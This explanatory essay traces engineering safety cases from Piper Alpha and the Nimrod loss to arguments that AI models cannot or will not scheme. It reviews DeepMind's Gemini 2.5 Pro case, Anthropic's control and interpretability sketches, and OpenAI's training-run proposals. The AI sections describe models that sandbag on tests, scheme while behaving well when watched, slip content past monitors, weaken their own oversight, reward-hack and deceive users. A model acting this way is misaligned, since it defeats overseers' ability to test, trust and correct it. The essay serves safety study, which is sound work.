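Cullen made 106 recommendations in November 1990. The main one, the government explained (Hansard, 1990), was that operators should keep primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would continuously review. The government accepted this and passed regulations in 1992. Every installation in British waters needed its own safety case, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its case.

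Under prescriptive rules, a regulator decides which precautions are necessary and inspectors check that operators have taken them. This works well for similar things, but offshore platforms are mostly one of a kind. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, argues that rule-makers could never have kept up with the technology. He worked on the new regime at HSE, so he isn't neutral. He adds that Cullen wanted both kinds of regulation, and Britain kept some specific rules alongside the safety cases.

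Britain's nuclear industry had used safety cases since the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links their development to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and Piper Alpha. Engineers write safety cases to work out how a disaster could happen before one does. The offshore industry could have borrowed the method from nuclear power at any time in the preceding twenty years, but adopted it because of Piper Alpha.

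### How engineers build a safety case

Engineers start by listing the hazards, such as gas leaks and ship collisions. They estimate how often each is likely to happen and how many people it could kill, then reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. In British practice, an operator can refuse a further precaution only if its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove.

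The engineers still have to explain why all this work shows that the installation is safe. They use a form of argument that Hawkins traces to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who separated a claim from the data behind it and from the reason for thinking the data support it. They split a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly with evidence. Hawkins, for example, starts with the claim that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, defines those terms, and divides the claim into separate claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

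Suppose an offshore operator claims that if a gas riser breaks, everyone aboard can survive in a protected refuge until the fire dies down. The operator argues that an emergency valve will cut off the gas in the pipeline, and that the refuge will protect people for longer than the remaining gas can burn. The table gives the evidence, with invented figures.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
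| The riser breaks no more than once in 1,000 years | Incident records from similar platforms |
| The valve fails to close only once in 50 attempts | Failure rates for valves of this type |
| The gas left in the riser burns out within 20 minutes | A physical model of gas escaping from a pipe |
| Everyone reaches the refuge within 10 minutes | Timed drills |
| The refuge keeps out heat and smoke for an hour | Fire tests on its walls and leak tests on its doors |

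On these figures, the yearly chance of a riser fire that the valve fails to stop is 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 50,000.

Now suppose a reviewer notices that the valve is on the platform's deck, and that a fire could break the riser below it. Gas would keep flowing from the pipeline to the break however well the valve closed. This is a defeater, a doubt that undermines a step in the safety case if nobody answers it. If one break in five happens below the valve, the yearly chance of a fire that the valve cannot stop is:

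1/1,000 × (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/50) ≈ 1 in 4,600

That is nearly eleven times the original figure, even though all the evidence in the table is still correct. Hawkins calls this an undercutting challenge because it casts doubt on the link between the evidence and the claim. A rebutting challenge would be evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a record of smoke filling a refuge of the same design within half an hour. Occidental's confidence in its permits was open to an undercutting challenge, since an absence of reported problems may only mean that nobody is looking for them.

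The operator could answer the defeater by moving the valve lower or protecting the riser from fire, either of which would also make the platform safer.

Engineers can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into much more common events. They can count how often valves stick in tests, pipes leak slightly, and people get lost in drills, and they can calculate much of the rest from physics. But someone first has to think of the sequence of events, and even a perfectly accurate failure rate for a valve would not reveal that the valve was in the wrong place.

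### The Nimrod's paper safety

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had met a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), says in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the military outsourced it to the aircraft's original manufacturers. No one at the Nimrods' home base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, when 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, still lacked proper treatment.

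The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Nimrod Review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, although it had leaked fuel repeatedly in that time. Shuttle officials had made the same mistake with the O-rings, treating past successful flights as evidence of safety.

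Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote long documents about it, partly to justify their invoices. Auditors checked that people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was any good. He recommended that the services write short "risk cases" themselves, with the people who flew and maintained the equipment playing a major part. (The Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.)

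Cullen had already heard several of these complaints while investigating the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a decade after he recommended safety cases for oil platforms. One witness told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice.

*Probative Blindness* gives a name to safety work that raises people's confidence more than its findings justify. The Nimrod safety case was arguably worse than no safety case, because it used up the best opportunity to find the fire risk and left officials believing that somebody had looked for it. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

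### Whether the offshore regime reduced accidents

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) contains the most detailed early figures. HSE looked at 13 installations whose operators had estimated each worker's yearly risk of death before and after planned improvements. On one platform dating from 1978, the estimate fell from 3.9 in 1,000 to 0.83 in 1,000. The platform held 155 people, and about as many again were on leave at any time, making a workforce of about 310. Multiplying the risks by 310 gives a fall from about 1.2 expected deaths a year to 0.26.

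Expected deaths across all 13 installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. This is a prediction based on the operators' own calculations, which HSE did not check against accident counts. The starting figure looks too high. These installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, so the same rate across the industry would mean 50 deaths a year, equal to the Piper Alpha death toll about every three years. Either the sample was unusually dangerous or the estimates were poor. HSE argues that many of the errors should cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is plausible, but three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement.

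HSE could not separate the effect of the regulations from everything else that changed after 1988. Nine of the 21 companies it surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Among offshore workers, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks, but the flawed Nimrod safety case also made people more confident.

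The faults that HSE's assessors found are more convincing evidence than the predicted deaths. By March 1995 the assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before HSE would accept their safety cases, and 575 more that might prevent acceptance. One operator agreed to add heat protection to the routes between the refuge and the lifeboats. Another replaced six mooring lines, and a third agreed to modify or replace a riser after questions about its emergency valve. One owner withdrew its safety case and stopped offering its drilling rig for work in Britain. Nobody knows how many deaths these changes prevented, but operators made or promised them without waiting for accidents on their own installations.

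HSE estimated that the industry would spend £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying with the regime by the end of 1995. Many managers complained about the paperwork.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection is confirmation bias. An author whose task is to argue that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it is not. Hawkins lists two related criticisms: engineers often write the safety case after finishing the design, when it is too late to change much, and they may treat it as merely a document to deliver. Feakins and colleagues make a similar complaint about the timing of early safety cases for AI.

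In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) also claimed that some industries using safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data don't support it. He seems to be right that her claim lacks support. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they can't show that safety cases reduced accidents either.

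Better records might not settle the question, because major disasters are too rare to reveal a trend and, as Wilkinson notes, counts of ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The best support he offers is a 2003 literature review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra. It found that writing a safety case improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, and that some companies had never before thought about their operations so systematically.

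Some supporters of safety cases are more critical of the evidence than Wilkinson is. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor" and accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They deny that engineers always wait until the end of development to write safety cases. They want to know whether safety cases do more good than other uses of the same money, but a direct comparison would mean assuring the same system twice, and few managers would pay for that.

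To counter confirmation bias, Hawkins proposes that each time the people writing a safety case divide a claim into smaller ones, they must look for defeaters before going further. This should help, although the same people are still checking their own work. Wilkinson relies on the regulator, whose job in Britain and Australia is to challenge the case rigorously.

However, the regulator may share the bias. In a 2014 exchange on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's suggestion that a regulator who reads a persuasive argument may adopt its author's way of thinking. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who certify airliners did not suffer badly from the same bias, though perhaps they do.

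A second reader is not always enough to catch the flaws in a safety case. According to the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence still accepted the case even though it had missed the fire risk. HSE's assessors had more power than QinetiQ, because oil companies could not legally operate a platform until HSE was satisfied.

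## Safety cases about whether an AI could or would deceive

A developer who has to show that an AI model will not scheme has no record of past failures to consult, unlike an offshore engineer, who can look up how often emergency valves stick. A scheming model could also distort the evidence by behaving well in tests. Researchers have been sketching safety cases about scheming since 2024, and Google DeepMind published one for an actual model in 2025.

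### Unable, prevented or unwilling

A developer can argue that its model is unable to scheme, that safeguards would stop it, or that it does not want to. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, gave one of the first full statements of these arguments. They connect them by splitting the risk into three probabilities:

P(scheming causes harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

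Suppose a developer estimates these probabilities at 20%, 10% and 5%. Multiplying them gives a risk of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. If the next model is clearly able to scheme, the first probability rises to 100% and the risk rises to 1 in 200, unless the developer can lower one of the other two. These numbers are invented, and Balesni and colleagues expect real estimates to be badly calibrated.

An inability argument usually concerns the first probability. A model can't scheme unless it can work out that people with different goals oversee it, and then play along with them, evade them or change what they want. A more modest version of the argument is that the model could scheme but lacks the skill to do serious harm, even if nobody tried to stop it.

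A control argument is that safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model schemed. An alignment argument is that the model would not scheme even though it could. The evidence could be either that tests would have exposed scheming or that training gave the model no reason to scheme. Balesni and colleagues consider the science behind alignment arguments "too nascent", so they use them only to support the other arguments.

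Inability and control arguments both require the developer to know the most that the model can do, so they are not fully separate lines of defence. A sandbagging model could appear unable to scheme and hold back when testers used it to attack the safeguards. The main proposal to prevent this is to train the model on excellent solutions to tasks just like those in the test. A model that learns to do well on the training tasks should find it hard to fail the test tasks on purpose.

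A model that is already sandbagging would supply poor solutions, so they have to come from another source. They also have to use the method that suits the model. If every example solves a physics problem with exact mathematics, a model that would do better by writing a simulation may never show its full ability.

Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases in the same year. All three concern a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, deliberately underperform in tests, and undermine monitoring, so its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. One sketch relies on reading the model's internal signals, another on control, and the third on showing that training does not reward deception. The researchers wrote that none of them fully succeeded.

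In the control sketch, a weaker model that the developer trusts classifies every response as safe, unsure or likely malign. The system withholds the unsure responses, and staff investigate the likely malign ones. If they confirm that a response was malign, the developer halts the deployment and publishes a report. Anthropic acknowledges that, under this sketch, a developer might have to delay a release because its monitor was not accurate enough, even with almost no evidence that the model was a threat.

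By 2025 Anthropic had promised in its policy to write a case of this kind for sufficiently advanced models. The policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, required an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed the argument from outside. It has two premises:

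1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first premise by arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. It based the second on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

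This structure is attractive because the developer needs to be right about only one of the two abilities. If there is a 10% chance that the model has the necessary stealth despite its test results, and an independent 10% chance that it has the necessary awareness, the chance that it has both is 1%.

Barrett and colleagues object that either ability alone might be enough for severe harm. A model without situational awareness could find the facts it needs in its instructions or in a document somebody gives it. A model without stealth could openly persuade staff to relax their oversight. If the model has an independent 10% chance of having each ability, the chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, compared with a 1% chance that it has both. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind argue that the model has neither ability.

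The 1% figure also depends on the two sets of tests going wrong independently. A model that sandbagged on one set would probably sandbag on the other.

### Two disasters without any stealth

The reviewers most directly attack the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change reached a powerful system because the usual checks failed, without anyone having to hide anything.

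Knight Capital is a weaker example than CrowdStrike. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike losses meet that definition, but Knight Capital lost less than $500 million.

DeepMind could reply that both disasters were accidents, whereas its argument was about deliberate, covert harm. (Its headline claim did not mention scheming, but the surrounding text did.) This reply has some merit, but accidents also show what a saboteur could do. If a faulty update can pass review because it looks like ordinary work, so can a deliberately faulty one. The model would need only enough stealth to make sabotage look like a mistake, which is much less than DeepMind's argument assumed.

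The damage one bad change could do depends on where the model is used, and the reviewers couldn't tell where that was. DeepMind's case covered "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. An offshore operator would have had to state which platform its safety case covered.

### Moderate and weak evidence

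For each claim about the tests, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule uses this ratio, but the reviewers answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | How strongly the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderately |
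| The model does worse than people on those tasks | Moderately |
| The model lacks the stealth of a highly skilled human | Weakly |
| The model fails the situational awareness tasks | Moderately |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weakly |

The evidence better supports claims about how the model did on the tests than about what it could do in use. The most informative results came from two of the stealth tasks, one in which the model had to find an opportunity for subversion and then hide what it had done, and another in which it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. A very stealthy model should have done better at both. In a third task, however, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56% of the time.

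Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked whether the model would notice that it could finish its job only by changing a configuration file. A model might fail these because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly, even if it understood its situation. Most of the tests took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up through stored memories.

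### The reviewers' counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not established its conclusion, not that the model will cause harm.

One concerns the use of test results. DeepMind acknowledged that the model might have been sandbagging but did not rule it out. Even without sandbagging, it takes many tests to show that a failure is very rare. If a system passes *n* independent and representative tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Three thousand clean tests would put the rate below roughly 1 in 1,000. According to the reviewers, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around 1 in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion clean tests.

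Another counter-case challenges DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind's published argument did not explain what the overseers would do or who could shut the model down. AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than anyone can read. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake. If the model helps write the software that monitors it, it can weaken its own oversight.

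The remaining counter-case is that DeepMind assessed the model but not the organisation around it. Test results for one version may not apply after an update unless somebody controls and checks the changes. DeepMind also gave no assurance that the model was unable to interfere with the testing software, or that managers would resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight.

The reviewers judged DeepMind's argument by the standard for a release decision, though they could not tell whether the company had used it for one or published it as research. They praise the argument as unusually explicit and commend DeepMind for publishing the tests. DeepMind had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters they list, but the reviewers object that it neither resolved those ten nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

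The review took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, with little help from DeepMind. This is a small effort for a model that might be used across Google, but it is slow for AI development. DeepMind meant its argument to cover only the model's immediate successors, within four months. Even a review begun on the day of publication would have used up most of that period, and this one appeared eleven months after the argument. The reviewers think that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have sent the argument back early and asked for the missing information.

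### Why motives are harder than abilities

An inability argument is valid for only a few months because developers are working to build the abilities that the model lacks. Situational awareness helps an agent work without supervision. Stealth depends partly on planning and creativity, which customers want. A model that can tell what people believe will be better at both conversation and deception. Barrett and colleagues recommend specifying in advance, for every such case, what behaviour would show that it no longer holds.

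Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to deceive, the developer has to rely on control or on a claim about the model's motives. A convincing argument about motives would be valuable because greater capability alone would not invalidate it, but it is much harder to make.

A model that breaks into a well-defended test server has shown that it can. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, but testers can respond with better tools and more time. Good behaviour is less informative about motive, because an aligned model and a patient schemer would both behave well. Anthropic points out that a malign model might do so indefinitely if it knew that misbehaving would get it shut down. Bad behaviour can be ambiguous too, as when Claude Mythos 5 mistook real computers for part of a simulation.

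There is also no failure rate to look up, and nobody knows how to divide a motive into parts and count how often each one fails, as engineers can with a platform's pipes and valves. The closest substitute is the rate of bad behaviour in tests. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This is useful progress, but the figures include only scheming that the tests provoked and the researchers detected.

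Anthropic's control sketch suggests a way to make such a rate more meaningful. Developers would build honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave that the model could not distinguish from real ones. The model would then misbehave in the honeypots at about the same rate as in real use. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 honeypots without an incident would give an upper bound on that rate of about 1 in 1,000. Over a million sensitive situations, that bound would still allow about 1,000 attempts at harm. The calculation also fails if the model can recognise the honeypots, and the newest models tend to be better at recognising tests.

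Further training may also change a motive that developers have already tested. Once Anthropic's reward-hacking model had learned to cheat, for example, any earlier evidence about its motives would have been out of date. Balesni and colleagues therefore make their alignment arguments conditional on nobody later modifying the model in a way that makes scheming more likely. That condition is hard to meet for companies that update their models often.

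### Checking what training rewards

Another of Anthropic's sketches tests whether training would encourage a motive to deceive, instead of trying to observe the motive itself. Researchers would give a model a notepad that the scoring system could not see, and adjust the model until its notes showed strategic deception between 10% and 90% of the time. They would then run the ordinary training and have a weaker model label the notes for deception. If the deceptive answers earned lower scores on average and became rarer during training, the training was probably not rewarding deception.

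Anthropic had not run this experiment. Even a perfect result would show only that one stage of training did not make the model deceptive, so the developer would need another argument that the model was not deceptive beforehand. A model that was deceptive 1% of the time might stay that way if training neither encouraged nor discouraged deception. The notes might also misrepresent the model's reasoning. Anthropic said it knew of no promising way to show in general that a model is not malign, and presented this sketch as ruling out one way a model could become malign.

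### What interpretability could add

Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, might provide evidence about motives that doesn't depend on behaviour. Anthropic's sketch uses dictionary learning, which breaks a model's internal signals into "features", patterns that each tend to appear with a particular concept. Researchers would look for features linked to deception or harmful plans, and software would end a session if the most worrying ones appeared.

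They could also strengthen the features linked to what the model treats as true, to steer it to act as if a test were unmonitored real use. Like suppressing a model's signal for "test", this would help show whether it behaves well only because it recognises tests.

The researchers would study model organisms to check whether the features mean what they seem to. The worrying features should appear whenever a model organism misbehaves, and suppressing them should prevent the misbehaviour. Suppression is the more informative test because a feature could accompany a harmful plan without contributing to it. The developer would also have to avoid using the features in training, because that could teach a model to hide them.

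All the evidence in the sketch was hypothetical, and Anthropic describes several ways in which it might not work out:

- A feature for harmful intent might also appear when the model writes dialogue for Voldemort, so an alarm would not always mean danger.
- The meaning of a feature might change during a long task.
- Strengthening a feature might produce such unusual signals that the model behaves abnormally.
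- Understanding the subtlest features might require an AI so capable that the developer couldn't trust it either.

The most serious difficulty is that the search may miss a feature. If the detectors find nothing, the model may have no harmful plan, or it may have one that the developer has no detector for. Occidental overlooked the second possibility when it trusted its permit system on Piper Alpha. Researchers can use model organisms to show that the detectors catch the kinds of scheming they thought to build, but nobody can yet show that there are no other kinds.

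Interpretability is therefore more useful at present for flagging possible problems than for ruling them out, and OpenAI already uses a related method in this way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The full monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. It supports a control argument, because it helps OpenAI stop a model that misbehaves, but it provides much less support for a claim that the model wouldn't try to misbehave.

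### The York criticism

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. In March 2026 they argued that AI safety cases mainly justify the release of a finished model. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system goes out of service.

They compare AI models with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines before release, but they trust an engine because of the careful decisions behind its design. In aviation, it would not be enough to argue that a system is safe because it did nothing bad in its final tests. In AI, the equivalent decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data, or considering before development whether a new architecture would make a model's reasoning too hard to read.

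The criticism is a little unfair to the early proposals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy, and it counts design and training as development. Balesni and colleagues warned that scheming could cause harm before release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this but find the treatment too brief. Their description does fit DeepMind's argument, which relied almost entirely on tests of an existing model. Barrett and colleagues make much the same complaint in their counter-case about the organisation.

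A larger problem for the York view is that AI developers know far less about which training decisions produce an honest model than aerospace engineers know about how design decisions affect safety, so a safety case can't yet guide AI design in the same way. Developers do know that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the misalignment that followed from cheating, and they can choose to keep a model's written reasoning readable. A safety case that began before training would at least make somebody record and defend these decisions.

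### Greenblatt's doubt

Ryan Greenblatt, whose work on AI control both 2024 proposals draw on, doubts that companies will produce safety cases strong enough to matter. If, within four years, a company builds AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work, he thinks the company has less than a 20% chance of making a high-assurance safety case. As an example of high assurance, he suggests a case showing that the company's total lifetime risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%.

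Greenblatt's reasoning about scheming shows why. He sees roughly a 15% chance that the evidence from model organisms and behaviour all turns out well and brings the probability of scheming down to about 3%. The developer would then still need to cut the risk by a factor of 12 to reach 0.25%. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that a control argument could not deliver even a tenfold cut without making the developer uncompetitive. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights from the most capable state hackers. These numbers are personal judgements, but the conclusion would hold even if they changed by a fair amount.

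He does not expect companies to stop if they can't make the safety case, because they might have to wait for years while competitors continued. He would not even want an unusually responsible company to stop alone, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. Anthropic later gave similar reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause.

Greenblatt also worries that writing a safety case encourages researchers to argue that a model is safe, when they should be collecting evidence about whether it is. Leveson makes a similar objection to safety cases in general. Feakins and colleagues take Greenblatt's complaint as support for their own, because developers in other industries are supposed to gather evidence of risk for a safety case throughout development.

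### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has since tried something closer to what the York researchers want. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding high-scoring results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

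According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report from a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's documentation for a training run must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Staff must review the training data, fix tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model is adjusting its behaviour to tests. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and any of them can veto the run.

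This answers much of the York criticism about timing, because a team that has to defend its training tasks before using them can still change them. However, reinforcement learning comes after a model's initial training on text, so the requirement comes too late to influence the choice of that text or of the architecture.

The proposal also addresses the worry about one-sided arguments by requiring another team member to write a dissenting report, which looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk. The training team has to reply. This should work better than asking authors to find their own mistakes, though the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is unsure that the proposal would be enough but thinks that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice.

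Greenblatt's prediction about pauses is harder to judge from events so far. Evidence about a model's conduct can apparently change a company's plans. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August, partly to gather "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security reports. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown more deception in tests than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had done.

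But these decisions delayed OpenAI by weeks or made it give up one version of a product, while Greenblatt's doubt was about pauses lasting years. GPT-6.1 Astra would have followed its predecessor very quickly, and OpenAI hoped to reuse its underlying model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company will hold back a product that its customers would dislike, so a harder test would be a model that customers loved but for which the company could not write a convincing safety case.

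OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The company says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on sandboxes and other security. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This helps with the concern that human testers may be less capable than the model they are imitating, provided the attacking models are really trying.

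After release, when a model has broader access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product. As containment loosens, the safety case therefore depends more on the argument about the model's motives, which has the least evidence behind it. This is hard to avoid, since customers have little use for a model in a sealed sandbox, but it means that success in the research stage is little evidence that the later stages are safe.

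OpenAI has also proposed rules that would bind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of ability thresholds before going further. Shared rules would address the problem Greenblatt raises, that a company falls behind if it stops alone. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model, a sensible start because researchers can measure this more directly than a model's motives. OpenAI has not yet proposed where to set the threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass.

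## The Large Hadron Collider, the 737 MAX and outside review of AI

The people who write a safety case are badly placed to find its mistakes, so companies and governments ask outsiders to check it. Outsiders can do this well only if they can see the relevant information, know enough to understand it, have no stake in the answer, and can make somebody act on what they find. The physicists who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider and the officials who reviewed the 737 MAX each met only some of these conditions.

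### Collisions that nature has already made

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons travelling at almost the speed of light. Before it started, some people feared that a collision might create something that would consume the Earth, such as a microscopic black hole or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. CERN's management had commissioned a safety report in 2003 and asked for a new one as the machine neared completion.

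Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, rely mainly on cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. A cosmic ray with at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts of energy produces a collision as violent as the LHC's. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of these rays hit each square centimetre every second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so the number that have hit it is:

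5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

CERN expected the LHC's two main detectors to record a total of about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions over the life of the project. Cosmic rays have already produced more than a hundred thousand times as many comparable collisions on Earth, and about a billion times as many on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at high speed and might fly straight through the Earth. Two LHC beams meet head-on, so what they create could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions therefore might not rule out the accident people feared.

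According to the review, black holes this small should evaporate almost at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking predicted but nobody has directly observed. If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped even the fast ones, and both have survived. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even stable, neutral black holes, which would require further departures from known physics. Black holes able to threaten the Earth would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers still observe such stars. This argument does not apply to theories with seven or more dimensions, but in those a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years.

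This is a strong argument because each step still holds if the one before it fails. But the reviewers were not fully independent. Four of the five worked at CERN, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the study of dense stars on which the review relied. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal critique, points out that the 2003 report had relied on black hole evaporation instead, and that the new study's argument depended on eight particular white dwarfs. A CERN committee nevertheless called the review "proof". Other physicists could at least check the review, since its figures and reasoning were public.

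### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raise a problem that better physics alone can't remove. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are calculating it on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

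The vertical bar means "given". Experts usually report only P(X | A), the probability of disaster given that they are right.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the disaster remains unlikely, say another one in a thousand. The total is:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

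The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times what the report claimed. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the calculation makes almost no difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. In this example, replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ would still leave a risk of one in a million.

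The answer depends heavily on P(X | not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues also answer the possible objection that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way a pencil could do this, so refusing to drop it seems just as risky. The LHC was different because physicists had described possible mechanisms for a disaster, however speculative.

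A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

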